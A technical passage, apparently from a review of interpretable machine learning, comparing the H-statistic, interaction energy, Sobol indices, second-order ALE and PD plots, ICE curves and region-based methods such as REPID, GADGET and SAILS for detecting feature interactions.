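The reversed comparisons match the condition derived above. The median ratio of main-effect energy to interaction energy was 736 for the true pairs and 103 for the false ones, so H² was about 0.001 for the true pairs and 0.01 for the false ones. The true pairs had more interaction energy despite their lower H², though most analysts would not take either value as a sign of an interaction.

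In one XGBoost run with 30 features, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them reached the top 15 by H². Pairs of irrelevant features took the other ten places. Their energies were four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair, but their main effects were also tiny. Their M/D was between 8 and 42, while the ratio for the true pairs went as high as 112.

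These counts come from synthetic functions in which many features have no effect. Near-zero denominators should be rarer in a dataset where every feature has some influence. Large differences in main effects can still make H rank a weak interaction above a strong one, as in the house-price example. Analysts of real data can't check the ranking against known interactions.

### The case for the ratio

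Friedman and Popescu chose the ratio deliberately because they wanted statistics that test whether an interaction is present. They say that an interaction can be highly significant without much influence on the predictions. Dividing by the pair's joint effect keeps such an interaction detectable in a model that other features dominate. For analysts who want only the influential interactions, they suggest replacing the denominator with the variation of the whole model, as in the total statistic. In Gao and Sun's example, this change leaves the real pair at about 1/101 and reduces the false one to about e²/101.

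Friedman and Popescu's procedure also limits the problem in two ways. It leaves out features that barely affect the predictions, which removes most of the near-zero denominators. It also subtracts the average H that a pair gets on artificial data without interactions. An irrelevant pair that tends to get a high H from fitting error should get a high H on those data too, so the subtraction should lower its score.

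Their simulation was also unlikely to expose the problem. They chose coefficients that gave the eight relevant features roughly equal influence, which limited how much main effects differed between pairs. Every pairwise statistic they plotted included x₁, x₄ or x₅, which are all relevant, so no denominator was close to zero. Greenwell and colleagues also computed H for pairs of irrelevant features.

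Another argument for the ratio is that it has no units. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it makes H easier to compare across features and across models. Changing a price from dollars to cents multiplies the energy by 10,000 but leaves H² unchanged, so the ratio helps when outcomes have different units. Comparing H across the features of one model is riskier, because H measures an interaction relative to its own joint effect, and the interaction with the higher H can be the smaller one. According to the same paper, nobody has established what value of H counts as strong, moderate or weak. No such threshold could identify large interactions, since the real interaction in Friedman's benchmark has an H of 0.40 and an interaction of any size can have an H of 1.

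### Energy as a share of variance

Interaction energy has a long-established counterpart in sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a model contributes to the variation of its output. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) set out the link in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. The link relies on the variances of the terms in the functional decomposition adding up to the variance of the predictions, Var(f), when the features are independent. The interaction energy D is the variance of the interaction between features j and k. Dividing D by Var(f) gives the second-order Sobol index, which is the same quantity as Friedman and Popescu's modified statistic.

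Sobol defined two further indices, which *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) describes for any set of features. The lower index sums the variances of all terms that use only features in the set. For a pair, it is σⱼ² + σₖ² + σⱼₖ², or M + D, which is the denominator of the pairwise H². Because it includes the main effects, it does not isolate the interaction. The upper index sums the variances of all terms that use at least one feature in the set. For a single feature, subtracting the lower index from the upper one leaves only the variance from its interactions, and dividing this difference by Var(f) gives the total H².

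For Friedman's benchmark, the variances follow from the formula:

| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.70 | 19.7% |
| x₂ | 4.70 | 19.7% |
| x₃ | 2.22 | 9.3% |
| x₄ | 8.33 | 35.0% |
| x₅ | 2.08 | 8.7% |
| x₁ with x₂ | 1.79 | 7.5% |

The pairwise H² is 1.79/(4.70 + 4.70 + 1.79) = 0.16, and the second-order Sobol index is 0.075. Engineers use the Sobol index for the same purpose as H. For example, *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares the Sobol index with PD-based and Shapley-based interaction measures on this function.

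When the features are independent, Sobol's approach also offers a calculation that needs fewer predictions. For each row, the analyst builds a hybrid row that keeps the values of some features and takes the rest from another row drawn at random. The average product of the predictions for the original and hybrid rows, minus the square of the mean prediction, estimates the lower index of the features that the two rows share. Subtracting the lower indices of the two single features from that of the pair gives D. This takes four predictions per row, or 20,000 for 5,000 rows, compared with 75 million for the direct calculation of H. However, a weak interaction is a small difference between large estimates, so estimating it takes many rows.

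When features are dependent, the terms are correlated, so their variances do not add up to Var(f). Energy can still be computed, but it is no longer a share of the variance.

### Choosing a form

The different forms answer different questions about the same interaction. The values below are for x₁ and x₂ in Friedman's benchmark, without noise.

| Question | Form | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the pair's joint effect do two single-feature plots miss? | H² = D/(M + D) | 16% |
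| How far does the interaction typically move a prediction? | √D | 1.3 units of the outcome |
| How much of the variation in the predictions does the interaction explain? | D/Var(f) | 7.5% |

An analyst can rank the pairs in one model by √D or D/Var(f), which always give the same order. √D works well when the analyst knows what size of effect matters in practice, such as $1,000 on a house price, while D/Var(f) is better for comparing models whose outcomes have different units. If √D is large enough to matter, H² can then help the analyst decide whether the pair needs a joint plot.

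The *hstats* documentation recommends √D for comparing feature pairs, and the package returns it when the user turns off normalisation and squaring. In the documentation's Miami house-price model, the interaction between distance to the ocean and house age is strong on both H and √D. Inglis and colleagues use √D throughout their R package, vivid.

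## What do second-order effect plots add to main-effect plots?

Scores such as H and √D give only the size of an interaction, while a plot can show its direction and the feature values at which it occurs. The usual main-effect plot shows the average prediction against one feature. Because it averages over all the other features, it can hide an interaction completely. A second-order effect plot covers two features at once.

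### What main-effect curves hide

Suppose f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. The partial dependence at x₁ = a is a times the mean of x₂, which is zero for every a, so the curve for x₁ is flat. The curve for x₂ is flat for the same reason. Someone who saw only these curves would wrongly conclude that the model ignores both features. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the prediction by 1 when x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is −1, but averaging over x₂ cancels these effects.

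Sloped main-effect curves can also mislead. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, both main-effect curves are straight lines with a slope of 1, but the model's slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂. If both features run from −1 to 1, that slope ranges from 0 to 2, and the curve for x₁ gives the correct slope only where x₂ is 0.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), the main alternative to partial dependence, hide the same interactions. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced ALE for data with correlated features, where PD relies on predictions for combinations that hardly occur. The local effect of a feature is the change in the prediction when that feature changes slightly. ALE averages the local effects among data points with similar values of the feature, then adds up the averages:

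ALE₁(a) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ to a, and the constant gives the curve a mean of zero over the data. To estimate the curve, an analyst splits the range of x₁ into K intervals with equal numbers of rows. For each row, the model predicts twice, once with x₁ at the upper end of the row's interval and once with x₁ at the lower end, with the other features unchanged. The analyst averages the differences within each interval, sums the averages from left to right and centres the result.

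For x₁x₂, the local effect of x₁ is x₂. When the features are independent, this effect averages zero near every value of x₁, so the ALE curve is also flat, although it would bend if the features were correlated.

### The joint effect or the interaction alone

The PD surface of a pair contains both main effects as well as the interaction, while the second-order ALE contains only the interaction.

For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1, the PD surface is the whole function and the second-order ALE is x₁x₂. In the corner where both features are −1, the PD surface is at its lowest value, −1, while the second-order ALE is at its highest, +1. The main effects alone would give −2 there, and the interaction raises the prediction by 1, to −1. A reader who mistook the second-order ALE plot for a plot of predictions would wrongly expect the prediction in that corner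 to be high.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the formula for adding the main effects back:

E[f(X)] + ALE₁(x₁) + ALE₂(x₂) + ALE₁₂(x₁, x₂)

In that corner, it gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, the value of the PD surface. The PD counterpart of the second-order ALE is the remainder in the numerator of H². The two are equal when all the features are independent.

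Whether to remove the main effects depends on the question. The PD surface is better for finding out what the model predicts for a given combination of feature values, but strong main effects can make the interaction hard to see. In Friedman's benchmark, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ accounts for only 16% of the surface's variance, so most of the visible slope comes from the main effects. The second-order ALE plot shows the interaction by itself, but getting back to predictions takes an extra step.

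The same caution applies to a single ALE curve. SLDS LMU's *Comparison of ALE and PDP* gives an example with strongly correlated features, where a curve height of 0.5 does not mean the expected prediction is 0.5 above average. Calculating the expected prediction also requires accounting for the other features and the second-order effects.

### How the second-order ALE is estimated

The second-order ALE starts from the mixed derivative in Friedman and Popescu's condition for an interaction. Before centring, it is

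∫∫ E[∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ | X₁ = z₁, X₂ = z₂] dz₁ dz₂

In practice, Apley replaces the derivative with the four-prediction difference test. The analyst splits each feature's range into K intervals, forming a grid of K² rectangular cells. For every row in a cell, the analyst computes the model's predictions at the cell's four corners, keeping the row's other features unchanged.

Take a made-up cell that covers houses of 100 to 120 square metres, 2 to 3 kilometres from the city centre. Two houses in the data fall into it, one old and one new. The model's predictions, in thousands, are:

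| House | 120 m², 3 km | 100 m², 3 km | 120 m², 2 km | 100 m², 2 km | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 330 | 290 | 370 | 320 | −10 |
| New | 360 | 310 | 404 | 340 | −14 |

For the old house, 20 extra square metres add 40,000 at 3 kilometres and 50,000 at 2 kilometres, so the difference is −10,000. Each house's own size and distance determine only which cell it belongs to. The average difference for the cell is −12,000.

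The method then accumulates the cell averages, so the value at any grid point is the sum over all cells both below it and to its left. If the cell described above is the second one in each direction, and the other three cells in that block average −6,000, −8,000 and −10,000, the value at the cell's upper right corner is −36,000.

This sum is always zero along the left and bottom edges of the grid, which brings main effects back in. For f = x₁x₂ with both features running from −1 to 1, the sum is (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), or x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1. To remove the main effects, the analyst treats the sum as if it were a model, computes its two single-feature ALE curves and subtracts them. With independent features this leaves x₁x₂ − 1, and centring removes the constant.

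### Choosing the grid

A fine grid leaves few rows in each cell. Apley's R package divides each feature into 40 intervals by default (*Package 'ALEPlot'*), which makes 1,600 cells for two features. With 5,000 rows, a cell holds about three on average, and about 70 cells would be empty by chance even if the features were independent. Under the same assumption, nearly three quarters of the cells would be empty with the 506 rows of the Boston housing data.

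Apley fills an empty cell with the average from the nearest cell that contains data. This substitute also affects the values further up and to the right, because the method accumulates the averages. Apley marks empty cells with black rectangles and suggests drawing the data points on the plot to show which parts rest on little data. Apley advises against dividing each cell average by the size of its cell and plotting the results without accumulating them, because this exaggerates the jumps in tree models, which accumulation smooths.

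Cells with one or two rows also make the estimate noisy. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) analysed this noise for single-feature curves in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. The part that comes from averaging within intervals grows with K/n. It is zero when the feature has no interactions, because every row in an interval then gives the same difference. By the same reasoning, the noise in a second-order ALE should grow with K²/n, since each cell holds about n/K² rows.

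Holding back data makes effect curves less accurate. Heiß and colleagues trained tuned XGBoost models on simulated data with 1,250 rows. Computing the curves on a 20% validation set instead of the training data nearly tripled the mean squared error of one feature's ALE curve, from 0.016 to 0.047, while the error of its PD curve rose by only 7%. Bias from reusing the training data was negligible in their simulations, so analysts can usually use all the rows they have.

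Too coarse a grid causes a different error. When Apley's formulas subtract the main effects and centre the result, they assign each row the value at the upper corner of its cell. For x₁x₂ with independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1 and a grid of K intervals per feature, the estimate in the lowest corner is (1 + 1/K)² instead of 1, which is 1.21 with 10 intervals and 1.05 with 40. A coarse grid also blurs any threshold that falls inside a cell.

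Software developers have handled this trade-off differently. The R package ale has a default limit of 1,000 intervals for a single feature but only 10 per feature for a pair, according to R-universe's *Package 'ale'*. To keep the average number of rows per cell constant for a pair, the number of intervals per feature, K, should grow with the square root of the number of rows, n.

*Package 'ale'* (Okoli, 2025) gives each category of a categorical feature its own interval, but the categories need an order because ALE adds up changes between neighbouring values. Education level has a natural order, and Apley codes it from 1 for preschool to 16 for a doctorate. For occupation or country, the analyst has to choose an order, preferably one that puts categories with similar people next to each other. Otherwise the model has to predict for unlikely combinations of feature values, which ALE is meant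 to avoid. A PD surface needs no order, since its value for each combination is computed separately.

### Cost

A second-order ALE plot needs four predictions per row, or 4n for n rows, however fine the grid. A PD surface on a K by K grid needs K²n, because the model has to predict for all n rows at every grid point. With K = 50, that is 625 times as many. For single-feature curves, ALE needs 2n predictions and PD needs Kn, which is 25 times as many at the same K.

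With 5,000 rows and K = 50, the second-order ALE takes 20,000 predictions, the PD surface takes 12.5 million, and the H-statistic takes 75 million.

The ratio of 625 overstates the practical advantage in some cases. An analyst can average a PD surface over a sample of rows, and for tree ensembles the algorithms of Liu and colleagues and of Wettenstein and colleagues avoid most of the computation. The extra predictions also make the PD surface somewhat more precise, because each point averages over all 5,000 rows, while a cell of the second-order ALE averages over only about two.

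### Reading a contour plot

Both displays are usually contour plots or heat maps, with one feature on each axis. A contour line joins feature combinations with the same value. To find an interaction on a PD surface, the reader has to check whether moving from left to right changes the value by the same amount at the top of the plot as at the bottom. Curved contours alone do not establish an interaction. For example, the contours of x₁² + x₂² are circles, but the function is additive.

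The second-order ALE plot of an additive model is zero everywhere, so any pattern beyond estimation noise is due to interaction. For x₁x₂, the plot is positive in two opposite corners, negative in the other two and zero along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The height at one point means little without the main effects, but the difference test works on any four points that form a rectangle. For two independent features, the test gives the same answer on both displays because the main effects cancel.

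Apley's census example shows how to read such a plot. The data describe 12 features of 30,162 people in the United States in 1994. An ensemble of 6,000 boosted trees predicts the log-odds that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The main-effect curve for age peaks at around 50, and the curve for weekly working hours rises until about 50 hours, most steeply between 30 and 50.

The second-order ALE shows that the effect of hours depends on age. Between 35 and 80 hours a week, the ALE rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Longer hours still raise the predicted chance of a high income for 75-year-olds, whose log-odds rise by about 0.6 once Apley adds the main effect of hours. The main effect must therefore be about 1.1, which makes the rise for 25-year-olds about 1.4. The longer week multiplies the odds of a high income by about 4 at age 25 and by about 1.8 at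 age 75.

Apley describes this as a larger increase in probability for the young, but the plot is in log-odds, and the increase in probability could be larger for the old. If a 25-year-old started with a 2% chance, the fourfold rise in odds from the longer week would add less than 6 percentage points. If a 75-year-old started with a 20% chance, a 1.8-fold rise would add 11. Few 75-year-olds work 80 hours a week, and the plot has a number of empty cells, so the estimates for this group are also less reliable than those in the middle of the plot.

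The PD plots for the census model were nearly identical to the ALE plots, so the main difference was the running time. On Apley's laptop, the second-order ALE took 15 seconds on a 50-by-50 grid. The PD surface took 35 minutes on a 20-by-20 grid, and would have taken more than three and a half hours at 50 by 50.

### What a score leaves out

H and √D square the interaction, so they lose its sign. The models x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ have the same scores, although the features reinforce each other in one and offset each other in the other. For the census model, a score would show that age and hours interact, but not whether long hours matter more for younger or older people.

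Scores also don't show where an interaction occurs. Suppose two independent features are spread evenly from −1 to 1. One model is x₁x₂, and another predicts +1/3 when the features have the same sign and −1/3 when they differ. Both have an H of 1 and a √D of 1/3. In x₁x₂, the interaction is close to zero in the middle and grows gradually to a size of 1 in the corners. In the other model, it has the same size everywhere and changes sign abruptly when either feature crosses zero. A second-order effect plot shows this difference, which would matter to a doctor if the features were the doses of two drugs, measured from a typical dose.

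Plots are a poor way to search for interactions, however. Heiß and colleagues object in their SAILS paper that second-order ALE plots are hard to read and that analysts need to know beforehand which pairs interact. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs, too many to inspect carefully. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* therefore recommends measuring interaction strengths first and then drawing PD surfaces for the pairs of interest. √D is a safer guide than H for choosing those pairs.

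ALE can also rank the pairs. Zhu and Apley propose measuring a pair's importance by the variance of its second-order ALE. When the features are independent, this variance equals the interaction energy D. With 5,000 rows, computing it for all 435 pairs takes 8.7 million predictions, far fewer than the direct calculation of H needs for one pair. The analyst can then plot the top pairs without further predictions.

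Two-feature plots also miss interactions that averaging cancels, such as x₁x₂x₃ with independent, mean-zero features. Zhu and Apley suggest a check for this. They add up the mean prediction, all the main effects and all the second-order effects, and calculate the share of the variance in the model's predictions that this sum reproduces:

R² = 1 − Var(f − f₂) / Var(f)

Here f₂ is the sum. A value close to 1 means that interactions among three or more features are negligible. For x₁x₂x₃ the value is 0, which means the plots capture none of the function.

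### Uncertainty bands and effect sizes

An ALE plot is estimated from a limited number of rows, and a contour plot doesn't show how much the estimate would change with other data. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) adds bands to single-feature curves by bootstrapping. The method draws a random sample of rows, with replacement, as large as the original data, and recalculates the curve. It repeats this process, typically 100 times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the results. The intervals must be set from the full data and stay fixed, because each sample has different quantiles and the curves would not line up if the intervals changed with them.

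If the same model is used for every sample, the band reflects only which rows were sampled. Okoli argues that for small datasets, the model also has to be refitted on each sample. In an example with the average mathematics scores of 160 schools, refitting made the bands much wider for most features.

Okoli also summarises each curve with effect sizes in the units of the outcome. The ALE range gives the curve's lowest and highest points, and the ALE deviation gives its average distance from zero, weighted by the number of rows. In the school example, the ALE deviation was 0.38 points for school type (public or Catholic) and 0.36 for a column of random numbers that Okoli had added to the data. An effect size therefore needs to be compared with that of a meaningless feature, and Okoli draws a band on each plot that contains the curves of 95% of random features.

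Okoli's 2024 paper applies these methods only to single features, but the ale package extends the bootstrap to pairs. An example in the manual requests 100 samples for the interaction between a diamond's weight and its clarity in a model of diamond prices. That model is a sum of single-feature terms, so the four-corner difference is zero for every diamond, and resampling the rows cannot produce an interaction. The example therefore shows how to run the command but not how wide the bands are for a real interaction. They are probably wider than for a single curve, because each cell contains fewer rows and accumulation sums the errors of many cells.

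Bands are also harder to draw on a surface, where colour already represents the estimate. An older function in the package, *ale_ixn*, colours the plot by quantiles of the outcome and puts values around the median in a separate group. This distinguishes regions where the interaction barely changes the prediction from regions where it has a noticeable effect, but it does not show how certain the estimate is. An analyst can partly show this uncertainty by bootstrapping the surface and greying out cells whose interval includes zero. Unless the analyst refits the model for each bootstrap sample, the result describes only the interaction in this one fitted model.

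## How can the form of an interaction be shown without a surface plot?

A surface plot covers one pair of features, which the analyst has to choose beforehand. Several other displays use a line plot of a single feature to show how much its effect varies across observations. Interactions cause that variation, so an analyst can start with one feature and then look for the features it interacts with.

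### One curve per observation

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). An ICE curve shows how the model's prediction for one row of data changes as one feature varies across its range and the row's other values stay fixed. The PD curve is the average of all the ICE curves, so an ICE plot needs no predictions beyond those used for the PD curve.

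If x₁ doesn't interact with any other feature, the other features move a row's whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so all the curves are parallel. In the table of four houses, the curve for size rises by 100,000 in a bad location and by 200,000 in a good one, so the curves are not parallel.

Large differences in the curves' heights can make differences in their shapes hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues therefore shift each curve by subtracting its value at the feature's minimum or maximum. All the curves then meet at that point and fan out if there is an interaction. A plot of the curves' slopes helps locate the interaction, because the slopes differ only where the feature interacts with others.

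In one simulation, the slope of x₂ is 5 when x₃ is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. For a boosted tree model fitted to 1,000 rows, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, while the ICE curves formed a cross. The slopes of the ICE curves for x₃ varied only where x₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, close to the true threshold of 0.

Effects that differ between individuals can cancel out in a PD plot, as they did in a model of a depression trial. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and the PD plot showed no difference between the treatments. For individual patients, however, switching treatment changed the predicted depression score by anything from −3 to +3 points. This range is almost 20% of the range of the observed scores.

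ICE curves don't show which other feature the plotted feature interacts with. Two rows usually differ in many features, any of which could make their curves diverge. Goldstein and colleagues suggest colouring the curves by a second feature. Colouring by marital status showed that the depression model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients. But the analyst has to guess which feature to use for the colours.

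*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) also notes that many overlapping curves become a "spaghetti plot" and do not show whether the model adds or multiplies its terms. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the curves can differ because of noise or overfitting, even when patients do not really respond differently.

### Splitting the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues' method, REPID, finds the partner features by sorting the ICE curves into groups of similar shape. It subtracts each curve's mean, then sums the squared distances between every curve and the average curve over a grid of points. They prove that this total depends only on interactions with the plotted feature. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, where all features have a mean of zero, a row's centred curve is x₁ + x₁x₂ and the average curve is x₁, so they differ by the interaction, x₁x₂. When the features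 are independent, the mean squared distance equals the numerator of the total H² for x₁, divided by the number of rows.

REPID then grows a decision tree on the other features:

1. For every other feature and every possible threshold, it divides the rows into two groups.
2. It measures the spread of the curves around the average curve of their own group.
3. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest total spread, and repeats the process within each group.

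Each final group is a region, such as "x₃ = 0 and x₁ > 0", with its own PD curve. The features used in the splits are the interaction partners. A partner's score is the share of the original spread that its splits remove, so main effects do not influence the score.

In Herbinger and colleagues' test function, the slope of x₂ depends on x₁ and x₃ and can be −8, 0, 8 or 16. Splitting on x₃ separates −8 and 0 from 8 and 16, and splitting each group on x₁ separates the two slopes within it. In a random forest fitted to 500 rows, the x₃ split removed 83.5% of the spread and the x₁ splits removed another 14%. The shares in the true function are 80% and 20%, so REPID recovered both features that interact with x₂ and roughly their relative strength.

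In a random forest for survival on the *Titanic*, the average curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare, and its splits together removed 64% of the spread. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival drops steeply from infancy to between 20 and 30. For women with a high fare or a middle- or upper-class ticket, it is high at every age. Passengers within a region still have noticeably different curves, which account for the remaining 36% of the spread.

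### Shared regions for several features

REPID produces different regions for each feature, so its plots are hard to combine. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalised it as GADGET. The analyst chooses a set of features to plot and a set to split on, and GADGET picks the split that most reduces the spread summed over all the plotted features. It can use Shapley values or the slopes behind ALE plots instead of ICE curves. If the splitting features include every feature that interacts with the plotted ones, enough splits remove all the interactions, and the joint effect of the plotted features within a region is the sum of their separate curves.

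In a simulation, the slope of x₁ was 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. GADGET split a neural network's curves at x₃ = −0.003, and this single split removed 98.6% of the spread among the curves for x₁.

For a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, GADGET split the data by whether it was a working day, which removed 88% of the combined spread for hour and working day. On working days rentals peak in the rush hours and dip in between, while on other days the pattern is reversed. The ALE curve for all days did not show this difference. Adding temperature to both sets led to a further split of the working days, which reduced the spread for hour by another 15%. The spread for temperature fell by only 3%, so a feature can be useful for splitting even if the splits barely reduce its own spread.

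In a model of COMPAS scores, which rate defendants' risk of reoffending, GADGET split defendants first by age and then by number of prior crimes. Predicted risk differed most by ethnicity and gender in two groups, defendants over 32 with more prior crimes and younger defendants with fewer. The overall curves showed only slight differences on average. The model was trained to imitate the scores, so the result does not establish how the commercial system works.

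When all features share the same regions, every feature's curve is split, even when the split is unnecessary. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a bike-rental model in which humidity interacts with no other feature. A shared tree would still produce separate humidity curves for working days and days off. The paper instead builds a predictive model from regional curves, with separate regions for each feature. In its user study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps of feature pairs. The study was small, but it supports using regional curves when readers struggle with surfaces.

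### Clustering the curves first

An earlier method, *VINE* (Britton, 2019), reverses the order of the steps. It clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then looks for a description of each cluster. The description comes from a tree with one split, which finds the feature and threshold that best separate the cluster from all other rows. VINE merges clusters with nearly the same description.

Britton checked the descriptions against the H-statistic on three datasets. The feature in a description was among the three strongest interaction partners, as measured by H, in 60.5% to 65.7% of cases, compared with 23% to 30% expected by chance. The descriptions are therefore not arbitrary, but the check is weak because main effects distort H.

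Herbinger and colleagues found a more basic problem with VINE when they applied it to their test function. With two clusters, it separated the curves sensibly by x₃. When they used five clusters, which were then merged into three, two of the three still mixed curves of different shapes. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and a group of similar curves may have no simple description. REPID avoids the second problem because it considers only groups that a threshold can define.

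### Why regions blur smooth interactions

A region replaces many curves with one average. This loses nothing if the interaction switches at a threshold, but a gradual interaction has no natural place to split. The two models in the previous section with an H of 1 and a √D of 1/3 show the difference. In the model that predicts +1/3 or −1/3 depending on whether the features have the same sign, one split at x₂ = 0 removes all the spread for x₁. In the model x₁x₂, the same split removes 75% and leaves two lines with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, although the model's slopes range from −1 to 1. Four equal regions remove 94%, but the analyst then has four curves to compare and may mistake the boundaries for thresholds in the model.

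Heiß and colleagues make the same point with an invented model of power consumption. Regions capture its different daily patterns on weekdays and weekends, but they no longer represent the ICE curves well once the hour of the day also interacts smoothly with temperature.

### Modelling the local effects

SAILS, which Heiß and colleagues proposed in June 2026, describes how the slope changes with each partner instead of splitting the data. For each row, it divides the change in prediction that ALE calculates by the width of the row's interval to get the local effect.

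Their example is f = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂. Its slope with respect to x₁ is

∂f/∂x₁ = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂

The separate term x₂ drops out because it does not change with x₁. At x₁ = 0.2, the main effect contributes 0.12 to the slope in every row, so only 0.5x₂ can vary. If x₂ runs from −1 to 1, the slope runs from −0.38 to 0.62. At x₁ = 0.8, it runs from 1.42 to 2.42. In any model, the main effects of other features drop out and the main effect of x₁ is the same for all rows at a given x₁, so only interactions with x₁ can make the local effects at that value differ.

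Within each interval, SAILS fits an additive model that predicts the local effects of x₁ from the other features. The curve for x₂ shows how x₂ changes the slope of x₁. To find the features that interact with x₁, SAILS tests whether each curve is flat, combines the p-values across intervals and corrects for the number of features. Heiß and colleagues treat the result as a rule of thumb, because the test assumes random noise and the local effects contain none.

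### Linear, product-separable or neither

Comparing a partner's curves across the intervals reveals the form of the interaction. An interaction is linear in x₁ if it equals x₁, minus its mean, times a function of the partner. It is product-separable if it equals any function of x₁ times a function of the partner, so linear interactions are a special case. Heiß and colleagues illustrate the forms with three terms:

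| Term in the model | Contribution to the slope of x₁ | Partner's curves across intervals | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁x₂² | 2x₂² | identical | linear in x₁ |
| x₁² exp(x₃) | 2x₁ exp(x₃) | same shape, different scale | product-separable |
| sin(πx₁x₄) | πx₄ cos(πx₁x₄) | different shapes | neither |

"Linear" refers only to x₁. The partner's effect on the slope can be curved, as it is for x₂. To measure linearity, SAILS pools a partner's curves from all the intervals and calculates how much of their variation a single curve explains (R²). To measure product-separability, it first divides each curve by its value at a reference point to remove differences in scale.

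If either R² reaches a threshold such as 0.9, one curve is enough to show how the partner changes the effect of x₁, up to a scaling factor in the product-separable case. Otherwise SAILS adds up the slopes across intervals, removes the main effects, and plots one curve for each interval of x₁, with the partner on the horizontal axis. This plot shows the same kind of information as a second-order ALE plot, but with lines instead of colours.

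### Simulations with known forms

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on a function of nine features, three of them irrelevant. In the basic version, x₁ has two linear interactions, two that are product-separable but not linear, and one that is neither. They drew 1,000 rows and repeated each of four settings 30 times. They applied SAILS to the true function, so errors in a fitted model could not affect the results.

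| Setting | Detecting partners | Recognising linear forms | Recognising product-separable forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise interactions, independent features | very few errors | perfect | perfect |
| Some features correlated with x₁, up to about 0.85 | still reliable | still perfect, with slightly lower R² | fails for strongly correlated partners |
| Independent features, with x₁x₂x₃ added | still reliable | no visible change | much lower R² |
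| Two more complex higher-order terms also added | slightly more errors | lower R², but still above non-linear pairs | much lower R² |

Correlation between features causes errors because the additive model centres each partner's curve within its interval. If x₃ tends to be high when x₁ is high, the mean of x₃ differs between intervals, so the curves shift up or down and their ratios no longer match. Higher-order interactions also cause errors because an additive model of the local effects cannot represent them. SAILS mostly erred on the side of caution, rarely labelling an interaction linear or product-separable when it was not.

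Heiß and colleagues suggest using the additive models' fit to warn of higher-order interactions, but the simulations give little reason to rely on it. The average R² was 1.000 even in the setting with the most complex terms. With 19 intervals, each additive model had about 53 rows and seven basis functions for each of eight features, so it had roughly as many coefficients as rows and could fit almost any data. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that this R² cannot detect overfitting.

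They also applied SAILS to fitted models, which learned different forms from the same data. According to SAILS, a support vector machine often learned linear interactions where the true ones were non-linear. XGBoost never learned a linear one, because its predictions change in steps. Yet in the basic setting the two models were almost equally accurate on new data, with R² values of 0.81 and 0.80. The form that SAILS reports therefore describes one model and may not hold for another that predicts equally well.

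### Power consumption in Tetouan

The real-data example is an XGBoost model of hourly power consumption in one zone of Tetouan, Morocco, with an R² of 0.92 on the last two months of 2017. Heiß and colleagues chose solar radiation as the feature of interest. SAILS detected interactions between it and all six other features, but no interaction reached the 0.9 threshold for a simple form. The interaction with wind speed came closest, with an R² of 0.889 for product-separability.

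The temperature curves show higher predicted consumption when radiation and temperature are both low or both high. Heiß and colleagues attribute the first case to lighting and heating and the second to cooling. Low radiation also raises predicted consumption during the day, which would fit people using electric light under cloudy skies. These explanations are plausible, but nobody knows the true interactions. The lack of simple forms may also come from the model, since XGBoost almost never produced them in the simulations.

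Smooth curves have the opposite weakness to regions. In the simulations, the additive models fitted a sharp bend in the effect of x₅ poorly, and the steps in XGBoost's trees often made the curves for neighbouring intervals bunch together. An ICE plot coloured by the partner can help an analyst choose between the displays. A few regions will describe the centred curves well if they form separate bundles, but SAILS will lose less of the interaction if they fan out evenly as the partner's value rises.

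## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

Partial dependence combines each value of the chosen features with every row of the data, as if those features were independent of the rest. If they are correlated with the rest, many of these combinations never occur, and the model's predictions for them can be badly wrong. Correlation also lets a model use an interaction where a main effect would fit almost as well. When features are correlated, H can fall to 0 for a model with an obvious interaction, or rise far above 1.

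### Predictions where there are no data

Apley uses 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁ to show the first problem. The points lie evenly along a segment of the line, apart from a small random error in each feature (standard deviation 0.05). The outcome is x₁ + x₂², with no noise and no interaction. Apley fits a regression tree with about 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation.

The PD of x₁ at 0.2 requires predictions for x₁ = 0.2 combined with every observed value of x₂, including the highest, even though x₂ is close to 0.2 in the data whenever x₁ is. The tree's predictions were far too high in the region with low x₁ and high x₂, where there are no data, so the PD curve was too high at low values of x₁. For similar reasons, the curve for x₂ was too low at low values of x₂. Both ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola.

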